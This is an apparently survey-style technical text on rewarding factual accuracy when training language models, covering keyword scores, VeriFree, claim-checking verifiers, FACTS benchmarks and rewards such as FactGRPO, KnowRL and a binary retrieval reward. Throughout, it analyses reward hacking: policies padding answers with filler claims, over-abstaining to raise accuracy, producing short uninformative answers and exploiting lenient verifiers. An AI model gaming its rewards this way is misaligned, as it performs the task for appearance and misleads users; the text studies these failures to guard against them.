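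The content score depends on keyword order. For each key point, a program finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, allowing gaps. It divides the length of this sequence by the number of keyword matches in whichever text has more. For a question about nosebleeds, the reference keywords might be "lean forward", "pinch" and "ten minutes". An answer with all three in that order scores 1. If "pinch" comes first, only two remain in order and the score is 0.67. If the answer gives the whole sequence three times, it has nine matches and scores 3/9, or 0.33.

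Dividing in this way was essential. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the policy wrote extremely long answers to include them all, and its average score on five instruction-following benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

The full method raised a 3B model's score from 9.6 to 31.1 after training on 10,000 examples. Using a learned reward model raised the score to 28.8, and ordinary training on ten times as many reference answers raised it to 30.5. The checks added 0.7% to the time of each training step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

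The benchmarks cover general requests and do not test medical or legal advice separately. Language models judged most of the answers. Like other fixed rules, the keyword checks miss negation, so "Never lean forward" would earn the same credit as the correct instruction. Jiang and colleagues have shown that training with keywords can teach a model to write fuller and better organised answers, but not that keyword checks can separate safe advice from its opposite.

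### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference more likely

In VeriFree, the method Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy writes only its reasoning, so there is no answer to judge. The training program then adds the reference answer and uses the probability the policy assigns to it, given that reasoning, as the reward.

A verifier that accepts only the exact text of the reference answer gives that text a reward of 1 and everything else 0. If the policy has a 40% chance of writing the reference after some line of reasoning, its average reward for that reasoning is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Reading that probability directly from the policy gives the same number without sampling answers, which removes one source of random variation.

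Each update makes a line of reasoning more likely if its reward beats the average for its group, and trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight proportional to the reward. Two earlier methods gave this training full weight whatever the reward. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages poor reasoning, because a model that has reasoned its way to seven apples still learns to write "6". Weighting by the reward reduces the effect of such examples.

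The calculation assumes that only one text is correct, which is a strong assumption outside mathematics. In the headache example, a policy might write "acetaminophen" 90% of the time and "paracetamol" 5% of the time. It would be right at least 95% of the time but receive a reward of 0.05.

Length makes this worse because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a policy gives each word of a 100-word reference a probability of 0.8, the whole reference has a probability of about two in ten billion. Zhou and colleagues trained only on references shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words).

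On such short answers, VeriFree did about as well as training with a verifier. VeriFree raised an 8B model's score from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, while training the same model with a 1.5B verifier raised it to 65.9%. At all three model sizes, VeriFree scored 1.3 to 1.9 points higher than the verifier on law but 0.6 to 3.6 points lower on health. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, the two 8B versions were within a point of each other in both medicine and agronomy. All these questions were multiple-choice, so the results can't show how well the models would answer in their own words.

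Jiang and colleagues tested RLPR, a related method that also uses the policy's probability for the reference answer, on long open-ended answers. Their 3B model averaged 27.5 with RLPR, 31.1 with their own method, and 26.7 with ordinary training on the same examples.

### When the reference is incomplete, wrong or easy to satisfy

All three methods would penalise "ibuprofen" if the only reference were "paracetamol". To address this, Jiang and colleagues use three references and take the best match for each key point, which raised their average from 30.7 to 31.1. They also found that their trained model's answers were about as varied as those of a model trained with a learned reward. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the correct answers in a mathematics experiment, and accuracy improved slightly. They call using a single reference a minor limitation.

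Neither experiment settles the matter. Equivalent forms of a number differ only in notation, and Jiang and colleagues' three references may well give similar advice because one model wrote them all. Judging answers is harder when two competent doctors recommend different treatments. Experts could list both treatments, but they can't list every good answer to an open-ended question. As long as the reference is correct, though, the likely drawback is that the policy gives a narrower range of advice.

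A wrong or outdated reference, such as the tenant's old appeal deadline, does more harm, because even a perfect equivalence judge will reward the wrong answer every time. Su and colleagues protect against this mainly by using experts' exam answers. Their good results with answers from web users and language models suggest that the method also works with less reliable references, but the test references came from the same collections as the training ones, so a policy that learned a common error from a collection would have scored well for repeating it. Zhou and colleagues used a large model to filter out poor examples, which can catch an obvious mistake but not a change in the law that is missing from the filtering model's training data.

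A policy can also learn to exploit a model verifier that accepts empty or evasive answers. Su and colleagues prompt their verifier to reject unclear responses, and they trained it on a changing policy's output partly in the hope of making it more robust. Zhao and colleagues use small programs to catch invalid or self-contradictory responses before they reach the model. Removing this group of rules reduced accuracy by 0.43 points, the largest drop among the seven groups they tested.

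VeriFree avoids having to judge whether two answers mean the same, because it does not reward the policy's own answer. It therefore relies entirely on its training data, since no step in the process would detect that the policy had reasoned well towards a correct answer missing from the reference.

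## Checking the claims in an answer against a source

Comparing an answer with the one-word reference "Paracetamol" can't catch a dangerous dose. A careful reader would look the dose up, and several research groups have built verifiers that do something similar. A model splits the answer into statements, a search finds the relevant passages in a trusted source, and the score is the share of statements that those passages support. The source can be far longer than any reference answer, so the verifier can check details that nobody anticipated.

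### What it means to agree with a source

The *evidence source* is the documents or list of facts that a verifier checks claims against. Suppose it is the clinic leaflet from the honey example, which reads "No honey under one year". A claim can relate to the leaflet in three ways.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | If the source is right, the claim must be right | A ten-month-old should not have honey |
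| Contradiction | The source and the claim cannot both be right | Babies can have honey from six months |
| Neither | The source does not settle the claim | Honey can carry spores that cause botulism |

An answer is *factually consistent* with a source if the source entails every claim in it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) similarly requires all the information in a text to appear accurately in the source, without contradiction. The statement about botulism is not factually consistent with the leaflet, even though nothing in the leaflet contradicts it.

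A factually consistent answer can still be false or incomplete. If a printing error changed the leaflet to "No honey under one month", the claim that a ten-month-old can have honey would be consistent with the leaflet but false and dangerous. The answer "Wait until the first birthday" would be consistent with a longer leaflet that also lists the symptoms of botulism, even though the answer mentions none of them.

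### From an answer to a score

Most methods follow the same five steps. The urea recommendation shows how they work:

1. **Extract the claims.** A model splits the answer into *atomic claims*, each carrying a single piece of information. The prompt that Singh and colleagues use turns the recommendation into four: apply 120 kg of urea per hectare of rice, split it into two doses, give the first at 21 days, and give the second at 45 days. The prompt excludes greetings, opinions and disclaimers.
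2. **Restore missing context.** "Repeat it 24 days later" means little alone, so a model rewrites it as "Apply the second dose of urea to rice 24 days after the first".
3. **Retrieve evidence.** A search finds the passages most likely to settle each claim.
4. **Label each claim.** A model reads the claim beside the passages and decides whether they support it. Some methods also separate contradictions from claims that the passages do not mention.
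5. **Aggregate the labels.** If an answer has T claims and the source supports S of them, its *factual precision* is P = S/T.

Unlike word overlap, claim checking ranks the correct urea answer expressed in weeks above the single-dose answer, provided the model labels the claims correctly. The source supports every claim in the correct answer, so its precision is 1. The single-dose answer gets the total and the first date right but the number of doses wrong, so its precision is 2/3. The answer "Apply fertiliser appropriately" contains nothing specific to check. If the model extracts no claims from it, the formula gives 0/0 and the developer has to choose a score.

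The result also depends on how finely the model splits the answer. If an answer gives the second date as day 65 but is otherwise correct, splitting the recommendation into four claims gives a precision of 0.75, while treating it as one claim gives 0. A policy could exploit the finer split by adding easy statements. If one of ten claims is wrong, precision is 0.9, and adding ten true claims raises it to 0.95 without correcting the error.

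### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave this approach its standard form in *FActScore*, which they applied to biographies with Wikipedia as the evidence source. A model's FActScore is its average factual precision over the prompts it answers. They defined precision relative to a chosen source, whereas earlier work had often treated it as agreement with a single global truth.

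They also acknowledged that the score ignores *recall*, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less. It can also raise its score by declining difficult questions, since the average leaves out prompts it does not answer.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states that the method assumes nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. These assumptions are reasonable for a film star's date of birth but much less so for professional advice. For example, Digital Green's reviewers sometimes recorded both an organic and a chemical treatment as valid.

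*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with several web searches. According to Singh and colleagues, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims and cost a twentieth as much. They add that web search is less useful in specialised fields, where authoritative knowledge may not be publicly indexed.

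The SAFE paper also added a measure of recall. Nobody can list every fact that a good long answer might contain, so the developer chooses a number K of supported claims that would be enough. *Recall at K* is the smaller of S/K and 1. The combined score, *F1@K*, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K:

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), where R is recall at K.

F1@K is 0 if an answer has no supported claims. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten has an F1@K of 0.90 when K is 10, 0.95 when K is 5 and 0.60 when K is 20. If F1@K were used as a reward, a high K would push the policy to write more supported claims, whether or not the reader needs them.

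Later in 2024, Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced VeriScore, which extracts only statements that evidence could confirm and leaves out opinions, advice and instructions. It sets K to the median number of claims in the answers to a given set of questions. Leaving out instructions suits encyclopedic writing, but farmers and patients often ask for them. VeriScore could check "the recommended rate is 120 kg per hectare" but might skip "apply 120 kg per hectare".

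### One overdose among ten claims

A parent asks how to treat a fever in a child who weighs 10 kg. A good answer gives the dose of paracetamol as 150 mg. Its nine other claims cover what the drug does, its American name, the gap between doses, the daily limit, fluids, clothing, avoiding aspirin, when to see a doctor, and the year paracetamol went on sale in Britain. A second answer differs only in the year. A third gives the dose as 1,500 mg, which could damage the child's liver. A fourth says only "Paracetamol can lower a fever".

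| Answer | Precision | F1@10 | GRPO advantage with F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.78 |
| Wrong year | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.47 |
| Tenfold overdose | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.47 |
| One correct claim | 1.00 | 0.18 | −1.72 |

Neither precision nor F1@10 distinguishes the answer with the overdose from the answer with the wrong year. Precision also gives the one-sentence answer a perfect score. F1@10 corrects this, but its very low score for the short answer lowers the group's average enough to give the answer with the overdose a positive advantage. Training on this group would make the overdose more likely.

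A stricter rule fails any answer that contains an unsupported claim. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule to test whether models' answers stay within a given document. The rule would reject the overdose, but it would also reject the wrong year.

Another option is to give important claims more weight. If the dose counted ten times as much as each of the other claims, the total weight would be 19. The answer with the overdose would score 9/19, or 0.47, and the answer with the wrong year would score 18/19, or 0.95. However, someone with medical knowledge has to decide that the dose deserves the extra weight.

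### True statements that mislead together

A patient's notes read: "She developed a rash. She started penicillin." A summary reverses the order: "She started penicillin. She developed a rash." The notes support both statements, so the summary has a precision of 1. But a doctor who reads it might conclude that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie to test this weakness. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and used GPT-4o mini to break each one into events. They then shuffled the events and had the model rewrite them as a smooth story in the new order. They made four false versions of each summary. The easiest to detect reversed the order of 80–90% of event pairs, and the hardest reversed only 5–15%. Human annotators checked a sample of 200 false versions and confirmed that the meaning had changed in at least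 96% of those at each level of difficulty.

The researchers then measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen false one. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time, practically the same as guessing. The best existing method, in which GPT-4o mini read the whole text and rated its consistency with the source, did so 64.23% of the time. FActScore used the same model to check claims, so splitting the text into claims had lost information that the model could partly use.

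Zheng and colleagues also proposed a repair, DoveScore. It separates events from descriptions and checks both against the source, then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts. With α as the share of claims that are events:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

E is the share of events that are supported, and D is the share of descriptions that are supported. O is 1 minus the share of supported-event pairs that are in the wrong order. The penicillin summary has two events, both supported but in the wrong order, so its DoveScore is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

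DoveScore reached 65.25% on the benchmark, which corresponds to a selection error of roughly 0.35, compared with roughly 0.50 for FActScore. This is a large gain over FActScore but only one point better than having the same model read the whole text. On the hardest versions, DoveScore scored slightly lower than whole-text reading, with 57.87% against 58.57%. The test used invented distortions of stories, so it can't measure how often medical or legal answers mislead in this way.

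Checking the order of events would not catch every misleading combination either. For example, a man who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, might ask what would help his sore knee. Sources may support both "You can keep taking warfarin" and "Ibuprofen relieves joint pain", but taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A verifier can detect the danger only if it checks the two claims together and its source covers the interaction.

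### Lost context, missing advice and unrecorded facts

A verifier can miss a dangerous dose if a model doesn't correctly restore a claim's context. Singh and colleagues' examples include spraying neem oil at 5 ml per litre of water and the insecticide imidacloprid at 0.5 ml. Suppose an answer recommends 5 ml of imidacloprid, ten times the correct amount. If the extraction step produces only "Spray 5 ml per litre", the search may find the neem oil recommendation and label the claim as supported. Restoring the wrong product name can cause the same mistake.

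Omissions are harder to detect because the verifier has no claim to check. Cheng and colleagues give the example of summarising why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with the financial report but doesn't explain the fall. They warn that models can "hack" a factuality score with such answers. They therefore use LLM judges to decide whether a response addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't.

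This catches empty answers more reliably than answers that leave out safety-critical information. A judge could reasonably decide that the back-pain answer that omits the emergency signs still addressed the question.

True claims that are missing from the source make it hard to design the reward. If every unsupported claim lowers the reward, the policy learns to leave out a warning about botulism whenever the source leaflet does not mention it. If only contradictions lower the reward, the policy can invent a clinical trial without penalty, as long as the source has no information about it. A larger source reduces the problem but is more likely to contain conflicting or outdated passages.

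### Testing against facts that experts have checked

Singh and colleagues built DG-Eval because they thought Wikipedia and ordinary web search were inadequate sources for agricultural advice. Reviewers with five to ten years' experience scored and corrected model answers to farmers' questions, adding local details such as planting dates and approved pesticides. Two reviewers independently scored 20% of the question-answer pairs, and a senior agronomist settled disagreements.

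The study used 11,966 of the expert-checked answers, covering 60 crops in Bihar. A model, prompted in several steps, then merged equivalent recommendations, looked for conflicts, and split the answers into 110,723 "golden facts", about nine per answer. Reviewers rechecked any serious conflicts.

To score a new answer, DG-Eval extracts its facts and compares their meaning with the golden facts for that question. "Three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days", but "apply urea after transplanting" does not match a golden fact that gives a dose and date. Recall is the share of golden facts that the answer includes, so the developer does not need to choose K. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that match a golden fact. A true and useful tip therefore lowers precision if the expert left it out.

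DG-Eval searches for contradictions separately, which lets it distinguish an overdose from a harmless difference in wording or approach. It compares quantities, timing, and whether the advice is to do something or avoid it. Under its prompt, two different methods for the same goal do not count as a contradiction, but a tenfold dose of imidacloprid counts as a severe one.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the checked material with supervised training, so DG-Eval measured the result and did not supply a reward. They tested the models on 1,197 held-out questions.

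| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of golden facts | 26.2% | 50.3% |
| Precision against golden facts | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| F1 against golden facts | 37.2% | 51.8% |
| FActScore, using Wikipedia | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Four agronomists compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the fine-tuned model in 203 of 308 comparisons, or 65.9%. They judged overall quality and could not declare a tie. Each agronomist saw different questions, so the study could not measure how far they agreed.

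Singh and colleagues suggest that FActScore did not reflect the improvement because Wikipedia lacks specialised agricultural knowledge. They also accept that the fine-tuned model may make claims that are harder to verify against general sources. Another possible explanation is that FActScore measures only precision. The table shows that precision against the golden facts also fell, by 11 points, and that F1 rose because recall nearly doubled. Much of the disagreement between F1 and FActScore may therefore arise because FActScore does not measure recall, rather than because of its choice of source. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would need to compare FActScore with precision against the golden facts.

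Other results from the study also show that precision alone can be misleading. Before fine-tuning, the small model Llama 3 8B had the highest precision in the comparison, 94.2%, because it gave very few facts, but its recall was only 13.4%. Training GPT-4o mini on about 62,000 human-checked and synthetic examples, instead of the original 12,000, raised its precision slightly, from 53.3% to 54.9%. But recall fell from 50.3% to 23.6%, below its level before fine-tuning. With about 130,000 mixed examples, F1 recovered to 52.7%.

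The method also suits some kinds of advice better than others. On a smaller set of 211 questions, average F1 was 61.1% for irrigation and 44.6% for harvest timing. Singh and colleagues point out that the right harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market, which is hard to capture in a fixed fact.

The contradiction counts are too small to show whether fine-tuning reduces contradictions. Across 200 pesticide questions, the fine-tuned models produced about three contradictions and the baselines six. If both groups were equally likely to produce a contradiction, nine contradictions would split at least this unevenly about half the time. A second model also rewrote the fine-tuned models' facts as friendly advice with safety precautions, so even a real difference might not be due to fine-tuning alone.

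Contradiction detectors can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with human judgements on answers about images. The detector found 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, but those people agreed with only 63% of the cases it flagged. Using such a detector in training would penalise many sound answers.

### How frontier developers measure factual errors

The FACTS suite from Google and Kaggle, a data science platform, tests factual accuracy in four parts: answering from a supplied document, from memory, with web search, and about images. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 examples. Kaggle runs the tests and keeps a private set, which makes it harder for developers to train on all the questions. The FACTS Score is the average accuracy across the four parts.

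The document test, FACTS Grounding, most closely matches the definition of factual consistency. A model receives a document of up to about 32,000 tokens and is told to use only that document. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports the whole response. The documents include medical and legal texts, but Cheng and colleagues avoided requests that need expert knowledge. A high score therefore shows that a model can keep to a given document, but doesn't show that it would give sound medical advice.

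The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses, of which human labellers had accepted 252 and rejected 68. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly accepted 35 of the 68 bad responses and wrongly rejected 42 of the 252 good ones, while GPT-5 wrongly accepted 22 and wrongly rejected 69. A judge that accepted every response would have made fewer mistakes than either, but it would have caught none of the bad responses. If ties count as half an error, the selection error is about 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.30 for GPT-5.

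In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the document test, with 74.2% against 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), from the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, reports that by March 2026 GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the search test with 85.6% and the memory test with 78.9%. Because the judges are so unreliable, a gap of a few points on the document test is weak evidence of which model is more faithful to its source.

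The memory test shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of factual errors. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. The remaining responses, about 41% of o3's and 31% of GPT-5's, were wrong or impossible to grade. Counting only correct answers ranks o3 higher because "I don't know" and a confident mistake both score zero.

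Developers also publish factuality results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI used a grading model with web access to check responses to prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, a news site, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible because a response can contain many claims. If it contains eight, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, it has about a 6% chance of containing an error. The rate per response is more informative for a patient, who acts on a whole answer.

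Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests with factual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes on the card, puts the model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified at 70.2%. On another test, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, 12.1% of its answers were wrong, the lowest rate among the models compared. These questions have short, settled answers, so grading the answers avoids most of the difficulties of splitting long advice into claims and checking each one.

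Comparing these figures across cards is risky. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because the graders, datasets and policies change. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had configured the original evaluation incorrectly.

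## Training models on factual consistency scores

Several research groups have trained models with rewards based on factual precision. The rewards differ in details that strongly affect what a model learns, such as an extra 1 in a denominator or a point for saying "I don't know".

Developers have good reason to want such a reward, because training on mathematics and code may make models less accurate about facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore to check long answers from two reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. Evidence supported 55.0% of the claims in DeepSeek-V3's answers but only 44.7% of those from the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The other reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored 13 points below Qwen 2.5 32B.

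### FactGRPO: precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward with three terms, and the method is now known as FactGRPO. VeriScore finds T claims in an answer and counts S of them as supported by web search results. The reward is then:

S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ. The main version sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, which leaves the precision term and a small bonus for relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

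The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also gives longer answers a higher reward at the same precision. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 9/11, or 0.82, on the main term. Adding ten claims that are true but irrelevant to the question raises this to 19/21, or 0.90. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) call these *filler claims*.

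The relevance bonus barely prevents this. If the judge prefers the original answer to the starting model's but doesn't prefer the padded one, the original earns a total of 0.92 and the padded answer earns 0.90. With twenty filler claims, the padded answer earns 0.94, more than the original.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this kind of padding in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. They then measured how each term affected training. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave it supervised training on about 3,000 examples, and used about 4,000 more questions for reinforcement learning. To calculate a win rate, they had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

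| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision in the table and the second-most supported claims, so a developer who looked only at those two columns would have chosen it. It also had the lowest win rate. When the researchers examined its answers, they found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant.

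The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is far too long for training. A faster version runs many checks in parallel and takes under five seconds, but it needs a lot of computing power, with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model running on 32 graphics processors.

For the final tests, the researchers used the original VeriScore and a stronger judge than in training, so the results are less likely to reflect only the quirks of one model. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure, so a weakness in it would affect both. No person checked the results because the researchers considered the estimated cost of $4 per answer too high. Like plain precision, the main term gives the tenfold overdose in the earlier fever example the same score as the wrong year.

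### KnowRL: a payment for declining to answer

A developer can also reduce errors by rewarding *abstention*, which means declining to answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, did this for questions with short factual answers. Their reward adds three numbers:

- 1 if the output has the required format, and −1 if it does not;
- 2 for a correct final answer, 1 for declining, and −1 for a wrong answer;
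- the share of facts in the model's written reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also scores the reasoning, adding the average factuality of the steps to a reward for the final answer.

If a model answers correctly with probability p, the average reward for attempting an answer is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, leaving aside the other two terms. The reward for declining is always 1, so, as Amatya and colleagues point out, declining has the higher average reward whenever p is below two thirds. More generally, if the reward is c for a correct answer, r for declining and −w for a wrong answer, the break-even probability is (r + w) / (c + w). A developer could use this formula to require more confidence for drug doses than for the names of garden plants.

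The two 7B models that Ren and colleagues trained were nowhere near two thirds. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before | 5 | 234 | 61 | 2.09% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, after | 5 | 173 | 122 | 2.81% |
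| Skywork-OR1, before | 7 | 229 | 64 | 2.97% |
| Skywork-OR1, after | 6 | 181 | 113 | 3.21% |

The DeepSeek model got five questions right both times, so its score on attempted questions rose only because it attempted 61 fewer. Skywork's score rose even though it got one fewer right.

Giving 61 fewer wrong answers benefits users, but the counts are too small to show that the model declined the right questions. If it had declined a random 61 of the questions it originally attempted, it would have kept about four of its five correct answers.

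Amatya and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Before KnowRL training, the model answered nine questions correctly and declined to answer 10.2%. Afterwards, it answered two correctly and declined to answer 93.0%. Its accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled, from 2.00% (9 of 449) to 5.71% (2 of 35).

The reward for declining to answer appears to have reduced errors more than the checks on reasoning did. When Ren and colleagues rewarded the DeepSeek model only for format and factual reasoning, 80.7% of its SimpleQA answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% when they rewarded format alone. Rewarding format and the final answer, including the reward for declining, lowered the share of wrong answers to 60.7%, and the full reward lowered it to 57.7%.

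They also tried a penalty of 1 for declining, the same as for a wrong answer. The break-even probability is then zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. At first, the model declined more often anyway. Later in training it began to guess, and it ended with 78.7% wrong answers.

### Binary retrieval-augmented reward: one error loses everything

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) drops partial credit. Its *binary retrieval-augmented reward* is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

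The training questions came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and included only those whose recorded answers contained facts that a verifier could check. A web search before training used each recorded answer as the query and stored up to ten pages per question. Questions with fewer than three pages were discarded. During training, a search program selects eight passages from the stored pages for each new answer, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them in a single pass. Because this verifier doesn't split the answer into claims, it processes answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

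The researchers trained two Qwen3 models and compared the method with four others. One was supervised training on the most factual of eight answers to each question. Another was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on stored pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with an LLM judge's rating of overall quality as the reward and the other with VeriScore.

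All values in the table are percentages. For long answers, the error rate is the share of claims without support in the evidence, averaged over two benchmarks. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it could say "I don't know", also averaged over two benchmarks. AlpacaEval is a general test in which an LLM judge compares the quality of answers to everyday requests, and higher scores are better.

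| Training | 8B: long errors | 8B: short errors | 8B: AlpacaEval | 4B: long errors | 4B: short errors | 4B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| Supervised | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 63.8 | 69.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| LLM judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
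| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

The paper's introduction gives a fall from 76.2% to 45.8% for long answers, but those figures cover only biographies.

For the 8B model, the binary reward beat VeriScore by only about three points on long answers. Its advantage was much larger on short answers and on AlpacaEval, where training with VeriScore lowered the score by 12.5 points. Training with the judge's ratings made long answers less accurate, which suggests that rating overall quality is a poor substitute for checking facts.

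The comparison with VeriScore is not a direct test against FactGRPO. The VeriScore reward here appears to lack the relevance bonus that raised the win rate by about 11 points in the FactGRPO experiments. The researchers also stopped that run after 1,000 steps, rather than the typical 2,000, to protect the model's other abilities.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. By the break-even formula, the policy should attempt a question only if it is certain to be right. To keep the policy answering, Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty, which discourages it from moving far from the starting model.

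This worked fairly well on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and other entities. After training, the 8B model declined 55.2% of the questions. The published figures imply that it answered 18.0% of all the questions correctly, compared with about 20.4% before. If it had declined the same number at random, it would have answered only about 10% correctly. When the researchers told the model to give its best guess every time, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its ability to answer. This is much stronger evidence of selective abstention than the few correct answers in the KnowRL experiment.

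### Claims that no document mentions

The binary reward penalises contradictions, while FactGRPO requires support. Suppose the only evidence is the clinic leaflet that says "No honey under one year", and an answer makes one of these two claims:

| Claim | True? | Passes if the rule is "supported" | Passes if the rule is "not contradicted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey can carry spores that cause botulism | Yes | No | Yes |
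| Boiling honey destroys those spores | No | No | Yes |

Neither rule distinguishes the true claim from the false one, and the false one could persuade a parent to give a baby boiled honey. Chen, Asai and colleagues prompt their verifier to accept information that is missing from the documents but doesn't conflict with them.

A good argument for the contradiction rule is that a failed search does no damage. If a search returns only irrelevant pages, a rule that requires support marks down every claim, including the true ones. Under the contradiction rule, every answer in the group earns 1, so the advantages are all zero.

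The drawback is that the verifier is most likely to miss false claims on topics with few documents. It can easily find a page that contradicts the wrong date for a famous battle, but it is less likely to find one that contradicts an invented treatment for a rare crop pest.

In the long-answer tests, the researchers counted a claim as an error if the retrieved evidence did not support it, even if the claim was an invented detail that no document mentioned. The error rate fell sharply, which suggests that the policy did not simply replace false claims with ones that nobody could check. But the tests asked about people and other entities with reference pages, where evidence is easier to find than for a farmer's local problem.

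### The effect on length

The two designs also push answer length in opposite directions. Suppose each claim a policy makes has a 97% chance of being correct, independently of the others, and the verifier never makes a mistake. The chance that a 30-claim answer contains no errors is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%.

| Claims in the answer | Average FactGRPO main term | Average binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
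| 10 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Under the binary reward, the policy could raise its average reward from 0.40 to 0.74 by cutting 20 of its 30 claims, without becoming more accurate about the rest. To gain as much while keeping all 30, it would have to reduce its error rate per claim from 3% to about 1%. In practice, errors tend to occur together and the verifier misses some, so the incentive to cut claims may be weaker, but the reward still favours short answers.

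Chen, Asai and colleagues observed this effect when they varied the weight of the KL penalty. At 0.001, the policy earned high rewards with very short, uninformative answers, since nothing in the reward required answers to be useful, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. But the AlpacaEval score barely changed in their main 8B run, which also used 0.001, so the safe weight seems to depend on the model or the details of training. They also stopped training if the model's score on any general benchmark dropped by more than 10%.

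With these safeguards, the 8B model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. But under the verifier's prompt, omitting information is not an error, so the earlier back-pain answer without the emergency signs would earn full marks.

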